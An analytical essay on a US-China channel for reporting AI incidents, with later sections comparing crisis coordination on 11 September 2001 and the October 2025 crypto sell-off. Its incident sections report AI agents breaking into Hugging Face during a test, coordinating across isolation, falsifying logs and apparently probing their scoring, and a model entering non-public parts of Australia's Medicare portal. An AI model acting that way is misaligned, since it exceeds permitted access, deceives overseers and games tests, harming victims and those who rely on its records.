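A similar rule for conventional weapons would require both countries to give up more, because both armed forces are automating. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone first specifies which decisions people must make.

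### What the agreement leaves undefined

An alert about a runaway AI system would have to pass through several hands:

1. The company that runs the system finds out what it did.
2. The company tells its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report abroad.
4. Someone sends the notice.
5. The other government checks the notice and decides how to react.

The September texts cover only sending the notice and don't specify who would send it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

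The role of private companies is new. The nuclear agreements of the Cold War covered weapons owned by the armed forces, so news of an accident travelled up a chain of command. Companies run most of the advanced AI systems and have reasons to delay reporting, such as lawsuits, embarrassment or an unfinished investigation. A California law of 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state emergency office. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the office isn't responsible for relations with China.

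Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, was more concerned about what happens after the alert. If AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) entered the other country's sensitive infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese company's agent had accidentally entered an American power grid's control system, American officials would want to know whether the agent had stopped, what it had changed, and whether they could see the company's records. They would also have to decide whether to disconnect the agent or strike back at the computers it came from. No agreement so far commits China to answer these questions or the United States to wait for the answers.

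The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but by 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How experts would fill the gaps

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government needs a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests that technical staff run the channel, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Technical staff could tell a harmless automated scan from an intrusion much faster than a diplomat could.

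The experts differ on how serious an incident must be to trigger a notice. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would allow a warning before anyone is hurt, but it could produce a great many notices once companies run millions of agents. Waiting for serious harm would produce few notices, and most would arrive after the damage.

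A sensible compromise would have technical staff exchange short notices about unauthorised access in a fixed format, as the nuclear risk reduction centres do for missile launches, and call senior officials only when an incident causes or threatens serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons, or something equally critical.

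Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government won't report its own deliberate attack, so the channel would mostly carry accusations and denials about such attacks. But if American officials learned that a criminal gang was using a stolen model against Chinese banks, they could warn Beijing without admitting fault of their own. So the easiest place to begin could be non-state actors, Bessent's original worry.

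Every notice reveals something, which may be a weakness in the victim's network or what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with a few technical details that reveal little. The sender could give the time of the incident, the network addresses involved and whether the agent has stopped, without explaining how the model works.

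Kelly and colleagues, who want the two governments to make a habit of talking, write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The institute is also developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a conflict. National leaders would type short encrypted messages on simple devices made only for this purpose. The messages would travel over a mesh network, in which each relay can pass a message on by several routes, so losing one cable or satellite wouldn't cut anyone off. The hardware and software are open to inspection, so no government has to trust equipment built by a rival.

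This matters because an AI incident may itself damage the ordinary network. If runaway agents are disrupting internet traffic, officials can't rely on email to explain the disruption, and they may not trust a message that gets through. CATALINK would suit the most serious of Sisson's cases, when two leaders must talk and few other channels work. It wouldn't help when a company hasn't told its government about an incident, which is the more common problem, judging by the evidence from 2026.

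### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents for hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

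OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August, covers the discovery:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI therefore took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents. During that week it had nothing to report, and the victim had already gone public. Even if OpenAI had then told Washington immediately, a hotline would have saved little time. If a notice takes a day by ordinary means and a minute by hotline, the hotline shortens the total delay from about eight days to seven.

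Both companies are American, so no foreign government needed an explanation. But if the victim had been a Chinese platform, the week from 13 to 20 July could have been dangerous. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and falsified logs, which closely resemble a state operation. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. That explanation is hard to believe without the agents' own records, and a Chinese official hearing it over a hotline might have taken it for an excuse.

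The channel could have helped in one way. Beijing, as the victim's government, could have used it to send Washington the network addresses and ask whether any American company recognised them. To answer, American officials would need the power to make companies check their records within hours. "We don't know yet, and we are checking" would be a useful reply on the first day but would sound evasive by the fifth. A domestic rule requiring companies to keep records of everything their agents do outside a test, and to search them on request, would have helped more than a faster channel.

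### The Australian Medicare portal, June 2026

OpenAI says that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients. Australian officials spoke publicly about the breach only after the Hugging Face attack.

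The US–China channel doesn't cover Australia, but the US and Australia are close allies, and an American official who knew of the breach could have telephoned Canberra the same day. The weak point was the path from OpenAI to the Australian government. Governments can't use a hotline to discuss a breach until the company has told one of them. The shortest route would have been for OpenAI to contact the agency that runs the portal directly.

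For incidents like this one, requiring companies to notify the owner of the affected system within a fixed time, wherever that owner is, would help more than a direct line between governments. The company's government could receive a copy of the notice and decide whether to involve diplomats. A notice is also more believable if it arrives before the victim finds the intruder, because a government that planned the intrusion would have little reason to send it.

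Both incidents would have met Triolo's trigger if the victim had been in the other country. The Medicare breach, as OpenAI describes it, fails Chan's test of serious harm, and the Hugging Face attack probably does too. A channel reserved for serious harm might therefore not have been used for either incident, even though another government would want to know how the agents behaved.

Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, told CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". Perhaps he meant attacks by foreign hackers. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the agents in both incidents belonged to an American company. It also suggests that he might not be receptive if Beijing called about an American model.

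### The two governments' positions on binding rules

Trump has mostly resisted limits on AI. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The Straits Times reports that at the time of the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

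His tone was softer after Shenzhen. Frudd reports that he announced "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. But at the summit he had also declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These statements could be consistent if he means that each country should regulate its own companies, which would leave little room for a treaty.

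China speaks more favorably of international rules than the United States does. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. This would give China more influence than a body led by Washington, and it would take years to set up. China is trying to catch up with American companies, and a binding limit on advanced models might keep it behind them.

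Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". War on the Rocks gives several reasons. Governments have lost interest in arms control generally, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect, and neither government wants to accept limits on a technology whose military value it can't yet judge. For the same reasons, neither side is likely to let the other inspect its laboratories.

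### Why a thin channel may still be worth having

The channel doesn't restrain either country's AI work, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks acknowledges this and argues for judging the channel as a confidence-building measure. Like the 1963 hotline, it requires so little that even a small effect would justify it.

The United States and Russia have already used such a line for computer incidents. In 2013 they extended the work of their nuclear risk reduction centres to cyber crises, and on 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn President Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Obama was complaining about a deliberate act, and an AI channel would probably carry complaints too. A private complaint that the recipient has to read is still better than a public accusation, because the other government can investigate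 before it has to defend itself.

An AI system can also create a crisis without interfering with anyone's computers. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, though that phrase may well be an exaggeration. One country can expose a false report about the other's actions by asking a single question, provided that the other answers and the country asking has some way to check the answer.

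The recipient can partly check the sender's account of an intrusion by an agent. If the sender lists the addresses the agent is using and says it will be shut down at 14:00, the recipient can see whether the traffic stops then. If it does, that shows the sender controls the agent and has chosen to stop it, which gives the recipient a reason to hold off retaliating for another hour. It doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker could stage both the intrusion and the shutdown.

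Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly on the US National Security Council staff, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with something easier, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. That would at least force each government to ask its companies what has already gone wrong.

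A channel could do harm if governments treated it as a substitute for domestic rules, or if officials took silence on the line as proof that nothing had happened. China has also left American calls unanswered in past crises, and a new line won't change that by itself. Regular use might help. The two sides could start by exchanging weekly test notices about an invented intrusion and timing how long a named company takes to answer.

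## Markets, militaries and diplomacy in one crisis: 11 September 2001 and current proposals

The new channel between Washington and Beijing would carry news of an AI incident, but nothing connects it to the stock exchanges or air-defence commands that might react to the same incident within minutes. Governments and exchanges have mostly prepared for one kind of crisis at a time. On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people, and soldiers, central bankers and diplomats all had to respond that morning. Investigators later reconstructed the day almost minute by minute, leaving an unusually good record of how well they coordinated their responses.

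### One timeline

Most of the times below come from the 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, and are in New York time. In the last column, "prepared" means someone with authority had set up the procedure or commitment beforehand.

| When | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September, 8:46 and 9:03 | Two airliners hit the World Trade Center in New York | – |
| 9:37 | A third hits the Pentagon | – |
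| 9:42 | Air traffic control orders every aircraft in the country to land | Improvised |
| 9:44 | The Fed tells banks that it is fully operational | Prepared |
| 10:03 | The fourth airliner, United 93, crashes in Pennsylvania | – |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to shoot down an approaching airliner | Improvised |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches air-defence staff, who don't pass it to their pilots | Failed |
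| 10:43 | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld raises the alert level of US forces | Prepared |
| 12 September | The Fed lends banks about $46 billion | Prepared |
| 12 September | NATO provisionally invokes its mutual-defence clause | Prepared |
| 13 September | Pakistan accepts seven American demands | Improvised |
| 14 September | Congress authorises the use of force | Improvised |
| 17 September | American stock exchanges reopen | Improvised |
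| 2 October | NATO confirms its decision | Prepared |
| 7 October | The United States begins bombing Afghanistan | Improvised |

### The shoot-down order

An order to use force normally went from the president to the defence secretary and then to a military commander. On the morning of 11 September, President George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida, and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had gone out to the Pentagon car park to help with the rescue. Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House, on a telephone line that kept cutting out.

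Some time between 10:10 and 10:15, an aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away. The aircraft was United 93, which had crashed at least seven minutes earlier. The reports of its position were probably based on a projection of its path. Cheney told the fighters to engage. He and Bush remembered an earlier call in which Bush had agreed to this, but the Commission found no written record of that call. Cheney called Bush at 10:18, and Bush confirmed the order.

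The authorisation reached the north-east air-defence centre in an internal instant message at 10:31. Officers there weren't sure how pilots should apply the order, so they didn't pass it on. The pilots circling Washington and New York had instructions only to identify aircraft. Cheney didn't know this, and at 10:39 he told Rumsfeld that he understood the pilots had already shot down a couple of planes.

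Other fighters had the opposite orders. The commander of an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air and contacted the agency. An agent passed on instructions to protect the White House, and the commander let his pilots decide whether to fire. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew that these planes had taken off, and the Commission found no evidence that the air-defence command NORAD knew either.

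The more serious failure came earlier, when nobody told the military about United 93. Staff at the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, heard about the hijacking at 9:34. At 9:49 a staff member at the FAA's command centre suggested that somebody decide whether to ask for fighters, and a colleague at headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never made the request, and NORAD's staff first heard of United 93 at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon were each running a separate conference call. The FAA representative who joined the Pentagon's call at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and couldn't reach anyone who did.

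Not everything should have moved faster. At about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane, five to ten miles away, and Cheney again told the military to shoot it down. The aircraft was actually a medical helicopter. The officers who held back the order made the helicopter safer, but they did so because they were confused, and they could just as easily have protected a real attacker.

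Air traffic control did much better, although nobody had rehearsed the decision it faced. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered all aircraft to land without waiting for his superiors, and about 4,500 landed safely. His order was easier to get right than Cheney's shoot-down order because an aircraft that landed unnecessarily could take off again.

### The American alert and the Russian exercise

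Rumsfeld raised American forces to Defense Condition 3, a higher level of readiness than in peacetime. The notes to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* chapter show how uncertain his authority to do this was. A minute after the announcement, Cheney asked Rumsfeld to check with the president. At 10:45 officers on the conference call were told to hold off, and about a minute later that the order stood. Rumsfeld had looked up the rules and concluded that he could give the order himself, and he briefed Bush at 11:15.

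Russia was conducting a military exercise at the time. *9-11*, a blog post that draws on its author's staff work, describes it as Russia's first scheduled live firing of air-launched cruise missiles since the Cold War. The timing was dangerous because the lead pilot of the fighters sent to Washington did not know that the threat came from airliners. He later explained that when he saw the Pentagon burning, he "reverted to the Russian threat" and imagined a cruise missile fired from the sea.

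President Vladimir Putin telephoned the White House while Bush was in the air, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, took the call in the shelter. Fournier's *US Russia forge new alliance out of terrorist strikes* quotes Putin as telling her that Russian troops were not going on alert and that "we are standing down". He also cancelled an exercise simulating a conflict with the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *Russia's Tattered 9/11 Promise*.

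Russia did take precautions. BreakingNews.ie's *Russia put troops on alert today after a spate of unprecedented attacks* reported the same day that interior ministry forces were on alert and the air force was taking anti-terrorist measures. These steps probably don't contradict what Putin told Rice, since guarding buildings and airspace at home is different from preparing for war with America. But an American analyst who saw only the headline might have mistaken them for war preparations, and Putin's call removed most of that risk. The call worked partly because the two governments were on good terms and neither suspected the other of the attack.

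### Banks and exchanges

Most of the Fed's response required no new authority. That was fortunate, because English reports in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* that six of its seven governors were travelling and out of reach, leaving only the vice chairman, Roger Ferguson. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, was flying home from Switzerland when the FAA closed American airspace, and his plane turned back to Zurich.

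A single governor could not have approved an emergency loan like the one the Fed later made to AIG, because such loans needed five votes. (In 2002 Congress let the available governors approve them unanimously if the others couldn't be reached, but at least two must be available, so this would not have helped Ferguson.) But banks could already borrow against collateral at the *discount window*, a standing facility, so Ferguson only had to announce that the Fed was "open and operating" and that the window was available.

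Banks needed the money because they normally pay each other out of what they receive. Bank of New York, which settled many trades in government bonds, had to evacuate its offices near the World Trade Center. Other banks could still pay it, but it often couldn't pay them. Lacker (2003), in *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001*, cites a press report that it was at one point $100 billion behind. McAndrews and Potter, in *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*, explain that banks which received less than they expected then ran short themselves, so the shortage spread to banks with no damage at all. Neely (2001) gives the Fed's figures:

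| Billions of dollars | Average Wednesday, 4 July to 5 September | 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Repo loans | 27.3 | 61.0 |
| Discount-window loans | 0.06 | 45.5 |
| Float | 0.7 | 22.9 |
| Deposits at the Fed | 19.0 | 102.7 |

Float is money that the Fed has paid to a bank for a cheque but not yet collected from the bank that owes it. It rose because the Fed moved paper cheques between regions by plane, and Sliney had ordered planes to land. His order was right for air safety, but it also delayed billions of dollars of payments and helped keep the Fed's chairman in Switzerland. Sliney could hardly have considered either effect in the few minutes he had. The Fed covered the delay by continuing to pay banks for cheques it couldn't yet present.

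Lacker calls the Fed's overnight lending "virtually preordained". Under the Fed's standing rules, banks could overdraw their accounts during the day, and any overdraft still unpaid at the end of the day became some form of overnight loan. He adds that it was lucky the banks were in fairly good health, because the same rules would have made it hard to withhold money from weak ones.

Some officials wanted the president to close every bank in the country. Ferguson objected that people would panic if they didn't know whether they could get their money, and the banks stayed open. The Fed also opened temporary swap lines, including one of up to $50 billion with the European Central Bank, according to Fox Business' *Remembering 9/11*.

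The stock exchanges had no comparable plan. The attacks came before trading started in New York, so share prices had not fallen and no trading-halt rule applied. The exchanges didn't open. One damaged telephone building carried about a fifth of the New York Stock Exchange's lines, and many trading firms had lost offices or staff. The Treasury, the SEC and the White House arranged the reopening with the industry, through a working group on financial markets that dated from the 1980s.

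On 14 September the SEC used its emergency powers for the first time, to relax limits on companies buying back their own shares. The Fed cut interest rates by half a percentage point before trading resumed on the 17th. The Dow fell 7.1% that day, less than the 10% that would have triggered a halt.

The disruption also reached Moscow, where the currency exchange stopped trading on the Thursday because it settled its dollar trades through Bank of New York. It resumed after switching to another bank. When the Commission reported in 2004, the three main American stock exchanges had agreed how to help each other in a disaster, but their plans still left out other exchanges and foreign markets.

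### NATO, Congress and Pakistan

Article 5 of NATO's 1949 treaty commits every member to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. On the evening of 12 September the 19 members agreed for the first time that the article applied, provided that the attack had come from abroad. American officials then presented their evidence, and on 2 October the secretary general, George Robertson, announced that the attack had come from abroad and the article therefore applied.

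This decision was well designed because it let the allies show support within a day but keep their final judgment until they had seen the evidence, much as SAC launched its bombers before deciding whether to attack. It also committed them to little, because Article 5 lets each member choose what action it thinks necessary.

On 14 September, three days after the attacks, Congress voted to authorise force, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The resolution, which Bush signed on 18 September, let him decide who was responsible for the attacks and had no end date. Congress gave up a good deal of control to act that quickly, although the votes were so nearly unanimous that a two-week debate might well have produced the same text.

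Diplomacy with Pakistan was even quicker. On 13 September Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, met Pakistan's ambassador and its head of military intelligence, who happened to be visiting. He gave them seven demands, including landing rights for American forces and an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission records that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had accepted all seven by that afternoon. The demands were few and specific, the right officials were at the meeting, and Musharraf had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

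The American armed forces were the slow part of the response. General Tommy Franks, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Commission that no off-the-shelf plan existed for eliminating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The lack of a plan gave American diplomats 26 days between the attacks and the start of the bombing, whereas Germany's detailed plan in 1914 had left its diplomats almost no time. The United States gained allies in that time, and by 18 September Secretary of State Colin Powell had spoken to 58 foreign ministers, but it did not reach a settlement with the Taliban. Pakistan's intelligence chief took American demands to the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and reported that his answer was "not negative on all these points". American officials correctly thought he was unlikely to hand over Osama bin Laden.

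### Forced sales in crypto markets, 10 October 2025

People made nearly all of the fast decisions in 2001, but computers made them when a diplomatic dispute hit cryptocurrency markets in October 2025. China had just tightened its export controls on rare-earth metals. On the morning of Friday 10 October, President Donald Trump threatened higher tariffs in response, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7% by the close. Shortly before 5 p.m. he announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. The stock exchanges had closed almost an hour earlier, but crypto exchanges were still open because they trade around the clock.

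Many crypto traders had bought with borrowed money. Suppose a trader puts up $10 to hold $100 of bitcoin. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out her $10, so the exchange's program sells her position shortly before that point without asking her. Such sales push the price down further, which triggers more forced sales. When this left some exchanges without enough money to pay the traders who had profited, their programs closed profitable positions too.

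CoinGlass, a company that collects trading data, counted more than $19 billion of forced sales within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The total was the largest on record, and probably an undercount, because some exchanges don't report every forced sale. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier on Friday to about $105,000.

The tariff never took effect. On Sunday Trump wrote that relations with China would be fine, and on 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. His announcement was a negotiating move made three weeks before the deadline, but the programs sold most of the positions within hours. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, later paid about $283 million to customers who had lost money because three tokens were badly mispriced on its platform, but most traders got nothing back.

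Stock investors had the weekend to think about the announcement, and the S&P 500 rose 1.6% on Monday. A pause would have given the crypto traders time to add money before the exchange sold their positions. It might not have saved them, because they had borrowed far more than the stock investors and would still have owed those loans.

### Proposals for a joint response

An AI incident could combine features of both cases, with a cause that is hard to identify, markets that react automatically and armed forces on alert. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect AI crises to spread from one area to another, for example from a cyber attack to a market panic. They doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules in normal times. They want governments to prepare texts and institutions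 now, ready for the brief opening a crisis creates.

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, whose scope and main obligations governments settle beforehand, with sections they can add or drop to suit the crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to sign. The example supports drafting early, but it is a poor guide to how fast governments could agree in a crisis, because the amendment took effect only in 2019 and governments negotiated it without the pressure of falling markets.

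There is better evidence for using existing institutions. Chatham House compares the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks and finance ministries could act at once, with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response. Its third case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. The Fed's lending in 2001 also supports using existing institutions, since it relied on a facility that banks already used.

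Chatham House proposes connecting technical experts with policymakers by giving the national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and forming rapid-response teams among allies. It also wants national emergency powers that start automatically under "pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". These would let officials quickly demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, subject to the courts and transparency rules. Choosing the triggers is the hard part, as it was for the triggered lending facility, and Chatham House doesn't propose any.

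In an essay for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala instead proposes slowing the machines through deliberate friction. How this would work depends on where the AI runs. A system in a central data centre is the easiest to supervise, because its operators can add checks and audit it. Systems on drones or ships are scattered and harder to monitor. Nobody can correct software inside a missile once it is in flight, so any friction has to come before launch. Marwala also thinks that in war a slightly slower system commanders can understand is safer than a fast one they can't. That is persuasive for a decision to attack, but less so for shooting down an incoming missile.

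Some writers on AI safety worry most about a sudden breakthrough. If a Chinese laboratory's AI began to improve itself within days, American officials might think the lead could become permanent. Without a previously agreed protocol for pausing development, their only credible options might be threats, sabotage or force. This argument is serious, but a pause would be much harder to verify than the removal of missiles from Cuba. The leading laboratory would also have the most to lose by keeping its promise to pause.

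BriefGlance's *AI Crisis Diplomacy* (2026) describes a panel that AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, helped to organise in New Delhi in February. One scenario the panel discussed was a convincing fake video that damages relations between two countries before anyone can check it. One suggestion at the summit was for governments to test AI models together in calm periods, so that regulators already know whom to call in a crisis.

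| Proposal | Who would convene it | Who could bind whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Existing bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board, UN offices and the network of AI safety institutes | Governments could bind companies at home; international bodies could bind almost nobody | The actual triggers, and any role for military commands |
| United Nations University | Nobody named | Each government could bind its own forces and companies | How long the friction should last, and why rivals would accept it |
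| Breakthrough protocol | Unsettled; presumably the leading AI powers | Only governments that sign | Verification, and what counts as a breakthrough |
| Joint testing | Non-profits and safety institutes | Nobody | What happens if the person who answers has no authority |

None of these proposals specifies how market halts, military holds and diplomatic contact would be timed together. The delays of 2001 suggest this would be difficult. Cheney's authorisation took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach air-defence staff, so a 15-minute trading halt that began when he gave it would have ended before they read it. NATO took a day to make its first decision and three weeks to confirm it. A common pause long enough to be useful to diplomats would keep investors from their money for days.

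### The risks of a joint trigger

Joining the systems with a common trigger, so that a market alarm also put armed forces on hold and a military alert also stopped trading, would cause more needless halts and holds. If the market alarm is wrong twice a year and the military alarm three times, separate systems produce two needless trading halts and three needless military holds a year. With a common trigger, there would be five of each.

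Requiring both alarms at once would reduce this number, but it would also miss real attacks. On 11 September the exchanges hadn't opened, so a rule that required share prices to fall first wouldn't have triggered a response. Two alarms may also share a source, as NORAD's displays did in 1979. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the Dow fell about 1% within a few minutes before it recovered. An official who took the fall as confirmation of the report would have been wrong, because the false report had caused it.

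A joint trigger also gives people new reasons to set it off. If a fall in share prices could make an army pause, an enemy might sell shares before it attacked. If a military alert could close the exchanges, investors would sell at the first rumour of one to get out before trading stopped, as they do when prices approach a trading-halt threshold.

A market closure could look like preparation for war. A government that expects to fight has reasons to stop investors from moving money abroad, and its rival's analysts know this. In July 1914 the London Stock Exchange closed the day Germany sent Russia its ultimatum. In 2001 nobody misread the closure, because the damage was visible on television.

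The cause of an AI incident might not be visible for several days. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face. If American exchanges closed during such a week and the alert level rose in the same minute, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a plan, and the two measures would in fact be connected.

Ordinary trading halts carry much less of this risk because their thresholds are public, and anyone can check that the S&P 500 has fallen 7%. A closure by official order is harder to interpret, so a government that orders one should immediately tell its rivals the reason and the expected reopening time. They might not believe the reason, but they could check whether the exchanges reopened on time.

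Sharing information is much less risky than sharing a trigger, and it would have done more good in 2001. By 9:34, FAA headquarters knew that United 93 had been hijacked, and the Pentagon's conference call resumed at 9:37. An FAA official on that call who knew this could have warned the military about 26 minutes before the crash, without committing anyone to shoot.
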